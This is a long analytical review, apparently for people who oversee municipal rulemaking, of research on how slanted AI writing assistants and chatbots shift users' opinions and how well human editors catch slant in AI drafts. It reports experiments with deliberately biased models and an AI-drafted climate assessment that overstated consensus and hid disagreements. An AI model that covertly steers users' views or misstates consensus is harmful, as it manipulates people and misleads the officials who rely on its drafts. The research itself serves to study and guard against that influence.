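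The largest budget changes in the paper's table came from pairs in which the person and the chatbot had opposing politics. The results therefore do not support the discussion section's claim that people moved even further when the chatbot shared their politics.

The mayors wrote down their own plan before they heard from the chatbot, so their anchor was their own plan. The chatbot's slant still affected the final budget. Forming a view first therefore does not fully protect people, at least when they then ask a slanted model for its opinion. In this task, 48 percent asked for the chatbot's opinion on their allocation, compared with about 6 percent in the first task.

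Fisher and colleagues also found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the chatbots used, but the chatbots framed the subject differently. The conservative chatbot talked about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one talked about a more equitable society, so a person could accept every sentence from either and still get a one-sided view.

### What conversation adds to co-writing

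Unlike a fixed text, a chatbot can answer a person's particular doubts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for the later GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. This fits the result from the essays on standardized testing, where the assistant had more effect than the list. In both cases, people's views changed more when they took part than when they only read.

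But in a conversation the user can see that someone else is arguing, whereas an accepted suggestion becomes part of her own text. This may be why bias was easier to spot in conversation. Of the people with a biased chatbot, 54 percent recognized it as biased, while three-quarters of those with the writing assistant found it balanced. The comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions.

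Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between people who noticed the assistant's bias and people who did not. They warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and that they could not randomly assign who noticed. In a few comparisons, people who said they knew more about AI than most were influenced somewhat less, which the researchers consider worth studying further.

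Both sets of experiments may have failed to test real convictions. Fisher and colleagues chose policies that few people had thought about, partly because people often consult a model on unfamiliar issues. Their participants may have been forming an opinion for the first time, and a new opinion is easier to influence than an existing one. This objection is weaker for the budget task, which touches on long-standing party priorities, and for the essays on the death penalty.

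It also matters less for rule proposals than for elections. Hardly anyone has a settled view on how far a data center should stand from a house or how many days a water department should have to replace a meter. If weakly held views are the easiest to change, editors are easiest to sway on much of what an ordinance covers.

### How long the shift lasts

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes right after the writing task, and Fisher and colleagues measured them right after the conversations. Nobody appears to have published a delayed follow-up of the co-writing result, so the best available evidence on whether the change lasts comes from conversations with chatbots instructed to persuade.

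In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes a second time, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15 percent of its original size, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

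Smaller studies differ on how long such effects last. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had faded after one week. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that a dialogue with an AI tutor initially corrected false beliefs better than a textbook passage did. Two months later, both still helped, but the tutor's advantage was much smaller. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found an effect on moral judgments that showed no sign of fading after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants, and the later result was barely significant even after the researchers had removed two outliers.

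If co-writing followed the pattern of the two large projects, a shift of 0.45 points would shrink to between 0.16 and 0.19 after a month and to about 0.07 after most of a year. That is a guess. The shift could last longer if people hold on to views they have put in their own words, or fade faster if they soon forget the assistant's arguments, which they didn't set out to think about.

The important interval for a rule is between drafting and adoption. An official who edits a draft and approves it the same afternoon is acting when the shift in her opinion is strongest. In Kingsland, where less than three months passed between the first draft and the vote, much of the shift could have worn off, unless the official kept returning to the same chatbot. Nobody has tested whether repeated use renews the effect or adds to it. The approved text stays in force even if the editor's opinion later changes.

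### Did participants mean what they reported?

Participants might have guessed the study's purpose and answered to please the researchers. To guard against this, Williams-Ceci and colleagues included unrelated survey questions and, in the second experiment, left several weeks between the two measurements. The warnings provide a further check. Participants who had just heard that the assistant was biased and wanted to please the researchers would more likely have shown some resistance to it, but the warnings did not reduce its influence. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that awareness of the task did not reduce the influence either.

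The long follow-up also helps answer the objection that people are telling researchers what they want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) argue that this would not easily explain an effect that is still measurable months later. Their argument supports attitude shifts from AI conversations in general, but not specifically from co-writing, because nobody has followed those shifts for that long.

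Someone who has just written an essay in favor of standardized testing may also feel odd giving it a 2 a few minutes later. She may choose a 4 to be consistent, without wanting to please anyone or having changed her mind. Unrelated questions and a baseline from weeks earlier do little to rule this out. People who accepted no suggestions also shifted, but this is only partial evidence against the consistency explanation, since they may have used the model's arguments in their own words. A second survey a few weeks after the essay would help settle the matter.

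A replication by other researchers would also help. The main evidence that inline suggestions change attitudes comes from the 2023 and 2026 papers, which share four authors, and no independent team seems to have published a replication by October 2026. Preregistration and large samples make a chance result unlikely, but the result could still depend on a quirk of the team's writing tool or survey that a different team might not reproduce.

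### Models that nobody told to take a side

In all of these co-writing and budget experiments, the researchers slanted the model on purpose. The evidence on ordinary chatbots is much weaker.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured the political positions of 43 models by having them answer the same questions as voters, legislators and judges. On the questions put to voters, every model came out on the Democratic side, though many took conservative positions on particular issues. They then randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. On average, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position.

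Nearly all of the attitude change came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Such instructions shifted attitudes by more than 10 points compared with conversations without them. When the models had no such instructions, the researchers detected no persuasive effect, and the results were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had defined in advance as meaningful. So a model can have a measurable political lean without changing its users' opinions.

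*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that in voice conversations, an assistant with no instruction to persuade still shifted opinions in one direction, by about two-fifths as much as the most effective one-sided version. By contrast, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found no significant overall change after people discussed self-driving cars with AI agents. But some of those agents adapted to the user's stance and tended to reinforce what people already thought. The average can stay the same when supporters and opponents move further apart, so the null result is weak evidence about influence on individuals.

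Some of the researchers behind the co-writing experiments defend their use of openly slanted assistants. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) call such an assistant an "analytic extreme" that makes the process of influence easier to observe. They argue that a supposedly neutral assistant also has to choose which arguments and examples to suggest, and that writers take up suggestions in the same way whether the bias is open or hidden. This is a good reason to believe that the same process operates with ordinary tools, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be. The result from Aldahoul and colleagues suggests that it could be too small to detect.

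The half-point shift is therefore best read as the effect a slanted assistant can have, and an official using an ordinary one would probably see a smaller shift. An ordinary model may still slant the text, however. Suggestions from a model that had not been instructed to slant them made essays by Indian writers more Western.

### From a reported attitude to a vote

Participants in these experiments marked a point on a scale or divided an imaginary budget. They didn't adopt any rules, and they had no constituents to answer to. People's stated beliefs are only loosely connected to what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behavior could be unrelated.

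Their own test with real money shows that behavior can change too. After a conversation with an AI model, people gave 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children than people who had chatted about something else. When the researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect. Giving away part of a £1 bonus in private is also very different from voting on an ordinance in public.

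An official's opinion is only one of several influences on a rule. Suppose an editor's rating of data centers has risen from 3 to 3.5. She may still write 600 feet into the ordinance because residents asked for it, the city attorney advised it, or the neighboring county uses that figure. Her colleagues, who never used the assistant, may outvote her. The shift could also matter more than one would expect from the rating if it affects which objections she raises or how she explains the draft to her colleagues.

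The participants were also mostly paid online volunteers, so it is unclear how far the results apply to officials, who usually know the subject better and have more to lose from a bad rule. Political knowledge may offer less protection than one would hope, since Aldahoul and colleagues found that people who followed the news or took an interest in politics were no harder to persuade. But an official who has administered a zoning code for ten years has knowledge that following the news doesn't provide. None of these experiments recorded working officials' opinions before and after they drafted a rule with AI.

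## Why views move during writing

Experiments have not yet shown why a slanted assistant changes people's opinions. There are at least five plausible explanations, and which one is right affects how drafts should be reviewed. If writers change their minds because they learn new arguments, showing them the other side might be enough to counter the slant. If their opinions follow from what they write, an official who carefully reworks a draft could be influenced more than one who only skims it.

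| Explanation | How the opinion would change | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | Suggestions give reasons the writer had not considered | A list of the same reasons works as well, and the effect builds up over time |
| Easier recall | Suggestions bring to mind points the writer already knew | The effect starts at once and reaches people who accept nothing |
| Deference | The writer takes the assistant for an expert | A warning about bias reduces the effect |
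| Self-perception | A writer without a firm opinion infers one from her own text | People who write little in the model's favor shift little |
| Cognitive dissonance | A writer who has argued against her own view feels uneasy and changes the view to fit | The shift is largest in people who freely chose to argue the other side |

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception in the 1960s as a rival to cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger had introduced in 1957.

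### Arguments, recall and deference

New arguments cannot fully explain why views move, because reading them in a list has a weaker effect. Jakesch and colleagues give another reason for doubt. In their experiment the slant was there from the first sentence and did not grow, whereas good arguments should convince people gradually, as earlier research had found with human co-writers. This evidence is limited because it concerns the text, not the writer's opinion, and because one suggestion can supply a new argument before the first sentence is finished. The steady slant therefore counts against a gradual build-up of arguments more than against new arguments in general.

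Easier recall fits the early slant well. A suggestion about cyberbullying can remind people of a problem they already knew about, and they may then give it more weight. This could also happen to people who read the suggestions but accepted none, whose views shifted too. The weaker effect of the list is harder to explain, since the list should have brought the same points to mind. But it may have been weaker only because people saw the list once. An experiment could test this by showing the list again at every pause.

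There is some evidence for deference. In the 2023 experiment, 84 percent of the participants who agreed with the model called it knowledgeable. But Jakesch and colleagues also read participants' comments and found little sign that they had felt obliged to go along with the model.

The failed warnings in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* are stronger evidence against deference, because people should trust an expert less once they know it is biased. In conversation, they do seem to trust a biased chatbot less. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 people in the United States discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to move them towards the view of most economists. Telling some of them beforehand that its training data leaned towards the opposing party made it less persuasive. Deference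 may therefore matter more when people can see that the assistant is arguing with them. But a warning that the assistant is biased towards their political opponents gives people more reason to resist than a general notice of bias does, so deference may still play some part in co-writing.

Deference doesn't easily explain why views shifted among people who refused every suggestion, since someone who saw the assistant as an authority would probably accept some of its text. Self-perception doesn't easily explain the shift either, unless these people put the model's points in their own words.

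Self-perception and dissonance also cannot explain how the slant of the first sentence got into the text. Both start from what the person has already written, so at most they explain how that text then affects the writer's opinion.

### Arguing for something you oppose

Psychologists have usually tested dissonance with the induced-compliance experiment, in which they ask people to write in favor of something they oppose. They remind some participants that they are free to refuse and tell others to write. Participants who were told to write can blame the instruction, so according to the theory they should feel less need to change their minds than those who chose to write.

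Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the induced-compliance experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most places the students had to argue for higher tuition fees at their own university. A third group wrote about other policies the university should look into. The table gives students' average support for the unpopular policy after writing, on a scale from 1 to 9.

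| Group | Average support |
|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 2.60 |
| Argued for the policy, told to do so | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies | 2.14 |

Reminding students that they were free to refuse had no detectable effect on their views (d = −0.03), although it did make them feel freer. Writing in favor of the policy had a small effect (d = 0.26), but the students still firmly opposed the policy afterwards. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues based theirs on had reported an effect of d = 2.40 for choice, with ten people in each group.

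Critics replied that the students who were told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so perhaps they too felt they had chosen. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that ratings in that group were even higher in nine earlier studies, and the researchers still counted those results as support for dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues agree that failing to replicate one type of experiment does not disprove the theory.

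People who co-write with an AI are free to refuse any suggestion. On the classic account, that freedom should make them more likely to change their minds after accepting one. The largest test of this idea did not support it, but did show that writing arguments for a position can move people towards it, even when they have been told to argue for it.

One explanation Vaidis and colleagues consider is that the inconsistency alone may cause dissonance, whether or not people chose it. They think Bem's self-perception theory is an unlikely explanation, because the students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, and the theory has no role for such feelings. But the discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the change in opinion. Among students who had freely argued for the policy, those who felt more conflicted ended up less favorable to it.

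The lack of an effect of choice seems a better objection to self-perception. A student who inferred her opinion from her essay should have given less weight to an essay she was told to write, since it reveals little about what she thinks.

Another possibility is self-persuasion, in which people convince themselves by thinking of reasons for a position. This requires neither free choice nor discomfort, so it fits the results best, although the experiment was not designed to isolate it. It could also explain why co-writing had more effect than a list, if people add their own reasons to the model's suggestions.

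### What writers do with a suggestion

To look for this kind of activity, Bhat and colleagues had 19 people in the United States and the United Kingdom write a post about social media with an assistant that either praised or criticized social media. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a replay of the session in a video interview, with every suggestion visible. The interviewer paused the replay at important moments to ask questions such as "What were you planning to write here?" This is more reliable than asking people to remember a whole session unaided, but participants may still have made up some of their reasons afterwards.

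Bhat and colleagues found that people mainly evaluate and elaborate on suggestions instead of first forming their own ideas. They call this reactive writing and divide it into three stages.

The first reason is attention capture. Participants began with their own memories, such as making friends during the pandemic or a wife losing friends over politics. But the assistant made a suggestion whenever they stopped typing for about two seconds, which is often when a writer is thinking. One participant, who started typing fast to keep the suggestions from appearing, said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

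Bhat and colleagues also analyzed logs from 1,291 of the 2023 experiment's sessions, and the results fit the interviews. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds, while the researchers estimated that the control group paused long enough for suggestions to have been visible for only 72. The difference suggests that people spent much of the time they saved by typing less on reading and judging the model's sentences.

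In the second stage, agreement-governed inclusion, writers decide whether to keep the suggestion. Most participants asked themselves whether they agreed with it, and usually kept it if they broadly did. One kept sentences because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

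Good prose also helped change writers' views. One participant thought the suggestions sounded like the work of someone who had researched the subject. After about four sentences, this participant and one other began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. This looks like deference, at least in some writers.

In the third stage, post-hoc personalization, writers adapted the suggestions they had accepted. They shortened sentences, swapped in words they used more often and added examples, but usually kept the main idea. One participant deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. The same participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then felt a need to explain why and wrote about personal experience.

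Here the writer supplied reasons for a claim the model had made, as self-persuasion requires. Bhat and colleagues suggest this may be how co-writing changes opinions, but they say their study cannot establish cause and effect. They did not measure whether people who personalized more also changed their minds more.

Rejecting a suggestion did not always end its influence. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wanted to argue against its points, so they still wrote about subjects it had chosen. Three of the 19 participants, including one trained writer, mostly found the assistant intrusive and tried to keep to their own ideas.

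### Suggested topics in text people typed themselves

Bhat and colleagues tested whether the model's ideas spread beyond the words people accepted. They sorted the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as loneliness or access to news, and measured how well the suggestions predicted what people wrote about, both in the whole post and in only the parts people had typed themselves.

| Measure | Whole post | Text people typed themselves |
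|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the text for each percentage point of suggestions about it | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Variation in topic frequency that the suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.4 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the posts written with it, but 7.5 percent of the text people had typed themselves.

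The results for whole posts are partly automatic, because accepting a suggestion about addiction puts the topic in the post. The results for the text people typed themselves are more interesting but harder to interpret. The assistant continued whatever the person was writing, so someone who had already started on addiction would get more suggestions about it. People who wrote longer posts also had more chances to see suggestions. The figures therefore probably overstate how much the suggestions influenced what people typed.

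Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the supportive one wrote more about global connections. Both groups also covered a narrower range of subjects than the control group. But these comparisons include suggestions that people accepted from the assistant, so there is good evidence that the assistant changed the topics of the posts, and weaker evidence that it changed what people typed themselves.

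If the weaker finding holds, it helps explain why people who accepted none of the AI's text also shifted their views. They could have persuaded themselves by writing about the model's topics in their own words. It would also mean that a city could not find all of a draft's influence by marking the AI's sentences.

### Why writers felt in control

Bhat and colleagues found that participants felt fully in control of their posts because they could always reject a suggestion or change it later. This is probably the paper's most important finding for human review. One participant noticed moving away from a "neutral stance" but was comfortable with that: "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Another denied being influenced because they had not used some of the suggestions. Even a participant who found the assistant too positive accepted a few of its sentences while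 thinking about how to delete them.

The writers were right that they could change any sentence, but they had no control over which ideas the assistant showed them. Knowing they could edit later also made them less careful about what they accepted. By the time they came back to a sentence, they might have added an example from their own lives, which made it feel more like their own. So being able to edit, which is supposed to protect writers from the model's slant, may have made them more likely to adopt it.

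The same could happen in a city government. A manager may leave a doubtful clause in a draft because the city attorney will read it, and the attorney may assume that the manager has already considered the clause carefully. Letting people correct a draft helps only if at least one of them has a standard to check it against.

### Two ways to test a clause

Bhat and colleagues describe reactive writing as a shift from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?" In practice, the question was often closer to "Do I disagree with this?", since people kept many sentences that merely didn't contradict their views. Someone reviewing a rule could instead ask what they would have written.

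A draft clause on the diesel generators that keep a data center running in a power cut might read, "An operator may test its backup generators on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., for up to four hours a month." An official who asks herself whether she disagrees will probably accept it, because the tests happen during the day, residents get quiet weekends, and four hours doesn't sound like much.

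Now suppose she had asked herself, before reading the clause, what a rule on generator tests should contain. She might have remembered that a school stands next to the industrial district and that residents complained last year about unannounced tests. She would have written a limit of two hours a month, outside school hours, with a week's notice to the neighbors. When she compares this with the draft, she finds three differences, including two concerns the draft doesn't mention. She may still accept four hours if an engineer tells her the generators need it, but she will have made a decision about the limit.

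Asking about disagreement is a weaker test because many different rules can pass it. If she finds any limit from one to five hours defensible, she would leave the limit unchanged whether the draft allowed four hours or one. The final rules would differ by as much as the drafts did, so the share of slant retained would be 1, even though she read both drafts carefully and had a preference of her own. If she had settled on two hours first and kept to it, both drafts would have led to the same limit and the share would be 0. The test also misses omissions, such as the school, because she can't disagree with something the draft doesn't mention.

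Her own proposal takes longer to produce and may be no better than the model's, since she may know little about generators or have a slant of her own. She also has to answer the question before she sees the draft. Once she has read "four hours", that figure and the draft's list of concerns are the first things to come to mind, and what she thinks she would have written may be partly a memory of the draft. Even answering first doesn't guarantee that she will avoid the draft's influence, as the budget experiment with the mayors showed. No published experiment appears to have compared the two questions by giving reviewers the same slanted rule and telling some to look for disagreements and others to write their own version first.

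## What editors keep and miss when handed a complete draft

An official who asks a chatbot to draft an ordinance sees all of the model's ideas before she has written anything herself, whereas people who write with inline suggestions see them one sentence at a time. She then has to decide what to change, and experiments on anchoring suggest why she may stop editing too early. Studies of translators, scientists and doctors who edit machine drafts give more direct evidence, although most of them measure style or factual errors, not slant.

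### Why people stop near the starting point

In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people move away from the anchor but stop too soon. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described this adjustment as a loop. A person checks whether the anchor seems plausible and, if it doesn't, adjusts it a little at a time until it does. Because a range of values usually seems plausible, she stops at the edge of that range nearest the anchor.

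Suppose an editor would accept any buffer between 450 and 750 feet around a data center. If the draft has 300 feet, she raises it to 450 and stops. If it has 900, she lowers it to 750. The drafts were 600 feet apart and her versions are 300 apart, so the share of slant retained is 0.5. Whenever the two drafts lie on opposite sides of her range, the loop implies

$$
\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{width of the range she accepts}}{\text{gap between the drafts}}
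$$

With drafts of 100 and 1,100 feet, her edited versions would still be 300 feet apart, a share of 0.3. Drafts of 500 and 700 feet would both pass the first check, so she would change neither and the share would be 1. This is only a sketch, but it suggests that a knowledgeable editor is better protected because she accepts a narrower range, and that editing leaves a larger share of a moderate slant than of an extreme one.

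Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. When someone considers whether 300 feet could be right, she looks for reasons it might be, such as small lots or quiet equipment. Those reasons are still on her mind when she chooses a figure.

Neither explanation has held up well. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) report in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that earlier tests had falsified selective accessibility. They then tested the adjustment loop in four preregistered studies with 898 people. If people move away from an anchor step by step, those with less time should end up closer to it, but none of the studies found this.

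In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a certain number, the anchor. Their estimates averaged 1,567 kilometers more with high anchors than with low ones, although the rivers were about equally long. A two-minute limit roughly halved the time people took without significantly increasing the anchor's influence. However, people with the limit didn't report feeling more time pressure than those without it, so this was a weaker test of time pressure than it appears. Anchoring disappeared in two of the studies, which used unusual ways of answering. The effect is therefore well established for ordinary numerical guesses, but psychologists still disagree about its cause.

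Anchoring also affects experts. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked experienced legal professionals to choose a sentence after seeing a sentencing demand. The professionals moved towards the demand when it came from an irrelevant source, when they knew it was random, and even when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice. That influence can't be justified as learning from a well-informed draft. But several sentences may be defensible for the same crime, which leaves room for an anchor to influence the choice.

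An analysis of anchoring in court, summarized by Palo Alto University, found somewhat weaker effects in criminal cases than in civil ones. Defendants who countered with their own figure undid little of the effect of the opening demand. If rules work the same way, a council member who proposes 900 feet in debate will not cancel out the effect of a draft that sets 300.

### How much of a machine draft survives editing

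Translators have edited machine drafts for years, so their work provides some of the best evidence on how people edit complete drafts. In *Post-editese* (2019), Toral compared edited machine translations with translations made from scratch by people, using three datasets and five translation directions. Translations tend to be simpler and more standardized than original texts, and they carry over features of the source language. Toral concluded that these traits are stronger in edited machine translations than in those made from scratch.

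A translator who leaves a sentence alone may think it is good. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), professionals revised translations without knowing which ones came from a machine. They changed only 37 of 150 machine-translated segments from German into English, and an even smaller proportion of the human translations. The amount of editing also depends on the language. In *DivEMT* (2022), which covered six languages, translators changed Ukrainian drafts the most and Dutch and Italian drafts the least.

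Researchers often measure this editing with the translation edit rate, which is the number of words an editor inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, divided by the length of the text. Others use edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the draft into the final version. Both measure effort reasonably well but are poor guides to slant. An editor who changes a buffer from "300 feet" to "600 feet" doubles it with an edit distance of one. Rewriting the preamble may change hundreds of characters without altering any obligation. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes a similar criticism of research on medical notes, where similarity scores for whole notes do not show what content doctors changed.

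Another approach is to compare the edited text with the editor's own writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) did this by giving 81 people tasks in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants wrote some of the texts alone. For the rest, they listed the details they wanted to include, an OpenAI model drafted about 150 words, and they edited the draft for at least two minutes. The researchers then scored how similar the texts were in style, using a program trained on texts by known authors.

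Editing made the drafts more like the participants' own writing (g = 0.55, an effect size on a scale similar to Cohen's d) and less like the model's (g = −0.41). But the edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participants' (g = 1.43). They also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than they resembled what the same participant had written alone.

The participants didn't notice the gap and rated their edited drafts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written themselves. The program may have picked up features that people don't consider part of their style, and the two kinds of text came from different tasks, so the measured gap could be too large. Still, if an editor feels that a draft now sounds like her, that is only weak evidence that she has replaced what the model put there.

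In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people with a background in computer science and gave each of them three abstracts to edit for an imaginary conference. They later excluded three people from the analysis. Some participants received the published abstracts of real papers, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o had written about the same research. The researchers told some people in each group whether a human or an AI had written the text. Three reviewers then compared every edited abstract with the published one, and editors could earn a $15 bonus if at least two reviewers accepted the edited abstract.

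| Abstract provided | Average edit distance (characters) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

When people didn't know the source, they changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones. They also found the AI abstracts easier to read, and people who found an abstract readable edited it less. Editors with doctorates instead changed the AI abstracts more, perhaps because they had learned from experience to look past fluent prose.

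People who knew that AI had written an abstract edited it less, if anything, though that difference could be due to chance. Their abstracts were still accepted somewhat more often (p = 0.08), which suggests that they may have chosen their changes more carefully. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of how well someone has reviewed a draft.

A complete draft can also replace the writer's opinion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those who had no access to one. If participants chose how much to rely on the model, those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more, which would explain part of the difference. The result still points to a slant that an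 editor can easily overlook. For example, an ordinance telling operators to take "reasonable steps" against noise sounds neutral but favors a data center over its neighbors.

### Climate scientists revise a machine-written assessment

The closest parallel to an expert panel revising a policy document comes from climate science. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) asked 13 climate scientists to assess the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. Experts disagree about how stable it is, and no experiment can settle the question soon, so the scientists had to weigh conflicting evidence. An assistant built on Google's Gemini models wrote an outline, which the scientists revised. The assistant then expanded the revised outline into a draft report, which the scientists worked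 on in groups. The process took about 46 hours of their combined time.

Buck and colleagues matched sentences in the draft with sentences in the final report that covered the same theme. They calculated

$$
\text{retention} = \frac{\text{draft sentences with a match}}{\text{all draft sentences}} = \frac{123}{131} \approx 94\%
$$

$$
\text{intervention} = \frac{\text{final sentences without a match}}{\text{all final sentences}} = \frac{168}{288} \approx 58\%
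$$

The scientists kept nearly everything in the draft and more than doubled its number of sentences. The assistant produced about 80 percent of the revisions at their request.

The 94 percent retention figure does not measure how much of the draft's slant survived. For example, the draft recommended refining a set of statistical warning signs for a collapse of the currents, but the final report recommended moving beyond purely statistical signs because they are prone to false alarms. Buck and colleagues count that sentence as retained, although its advice changed considerably. To measure the share of slant retained, they would have needed a second group of scientists to edit a draft that leaned the other way.

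Some changes clearly did correct a slant. The assistant's draft stated that there was full scientific consensus that the currents were weakening, and the scientists contradicted it. They also lowered, from medium to low, the stated confidence that humans had caused the weakening, and added evidence the assistant had missed suggesting the currents had been more stable. In general, Buck and colleagues found that the assistant smoothed over disagreements to tell a unified story, and the experts put them back in.

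The paper concludes that the draft did not limit the assessment, but the evidence for this is weaker. People can add a lot to a text and still organize their additions around its topics. When asked whether the assistant's draft had anchored their thinking, four of the 13 scientists agreed, three disagreed and six were neutral. No comparable group worked without a draft, so we can't tell what the scientists would have emphasized on their own. The scientists are also among the paper's authors, alongside staff at Google DeepMind.

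### Different faults need different kinds of review

The scientists corrected an overstated claim, revised a judgment and supplied missing evidence. These are separate tasks, and someone good at one may be poor at another.

| Task | Example in an ordinance on data centers | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a false statement | The ordinance names a zoning district that doesn't exist | The city's code |
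| Contesting a defensible but one-sided choice | Data centers must stand 300 feet from homes | A view of her own about the distance |
| Noticing what is absent | The ordinance never mentions water use | A list of topics from outside the draft |

Most research on professionals who review AI drafts is about correcting false statements, and much of it is encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Doctors also don't simply send whatever a model gives them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the pilots at working clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

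In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians edited notes that a model had drafted. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the invented treatment, and only the least experienced left it in. The physicians could check the false statement against a record of what had happened to the patient, which contradicted it.

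In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one radiologist and two residents write reports on 20 chest scans, starting from either a GPT-4 draft or a standard template. The researchers deliberately added one to three errors to half of the AI drafts, such as including a finding that wasn't on the scan or leaving out one that was. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors when the readers started from AI drafts and 0.38 when they started from templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI drafts also cut the median time per report from 573 to 435 seconds.

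The researchers didn't count how many planted errors the readers caught. But about 15 of the 30 AI drafts probably started with at least one planted error, and the 30 final reports contained about eight clinically significant errors in total. The readers must have removed some of the planted errors, unless many were too minor to be clinically significant.

Acosta and colleagues used a template describing a healthy chest for comparison. The template was also a complete draft, and it was wrong about every patient with a visible problem, so they compared two flawed drafts, not a flawed draft and an empty page. With only three readers, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction. Several of the researchers also work part-time for a radiology AI company.

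A larger experiment gives less reason for confidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

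| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences probably exaggerate the harm from a wrong suggestion, because a right one may have helped people do better than they would have alone. Even so, very experienced readers with the image in front of them gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A wrong rating is harder to notice than a splint that nobody applied. It is the error in these studies most like a badly chosen buffer distance, although a mammogram rating at least has a correct answer.

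### Why catching errors doesn't show that reviewers contest one-sided choices

An engineer can measure whether a generator stays under a 65-decibel limit. To contest the limit itself, she needs her own idea of what is fair, and people engaged in reactive writing often don't form one.

In the adjustment loop, false statements fall outside the range any informed reviewer would accept, but defensible choices are within it by definition. Two drafts can be slanted differently and both be defensible, so a reviewer who corrects every falsehood could still leave the whole difference between them in place.

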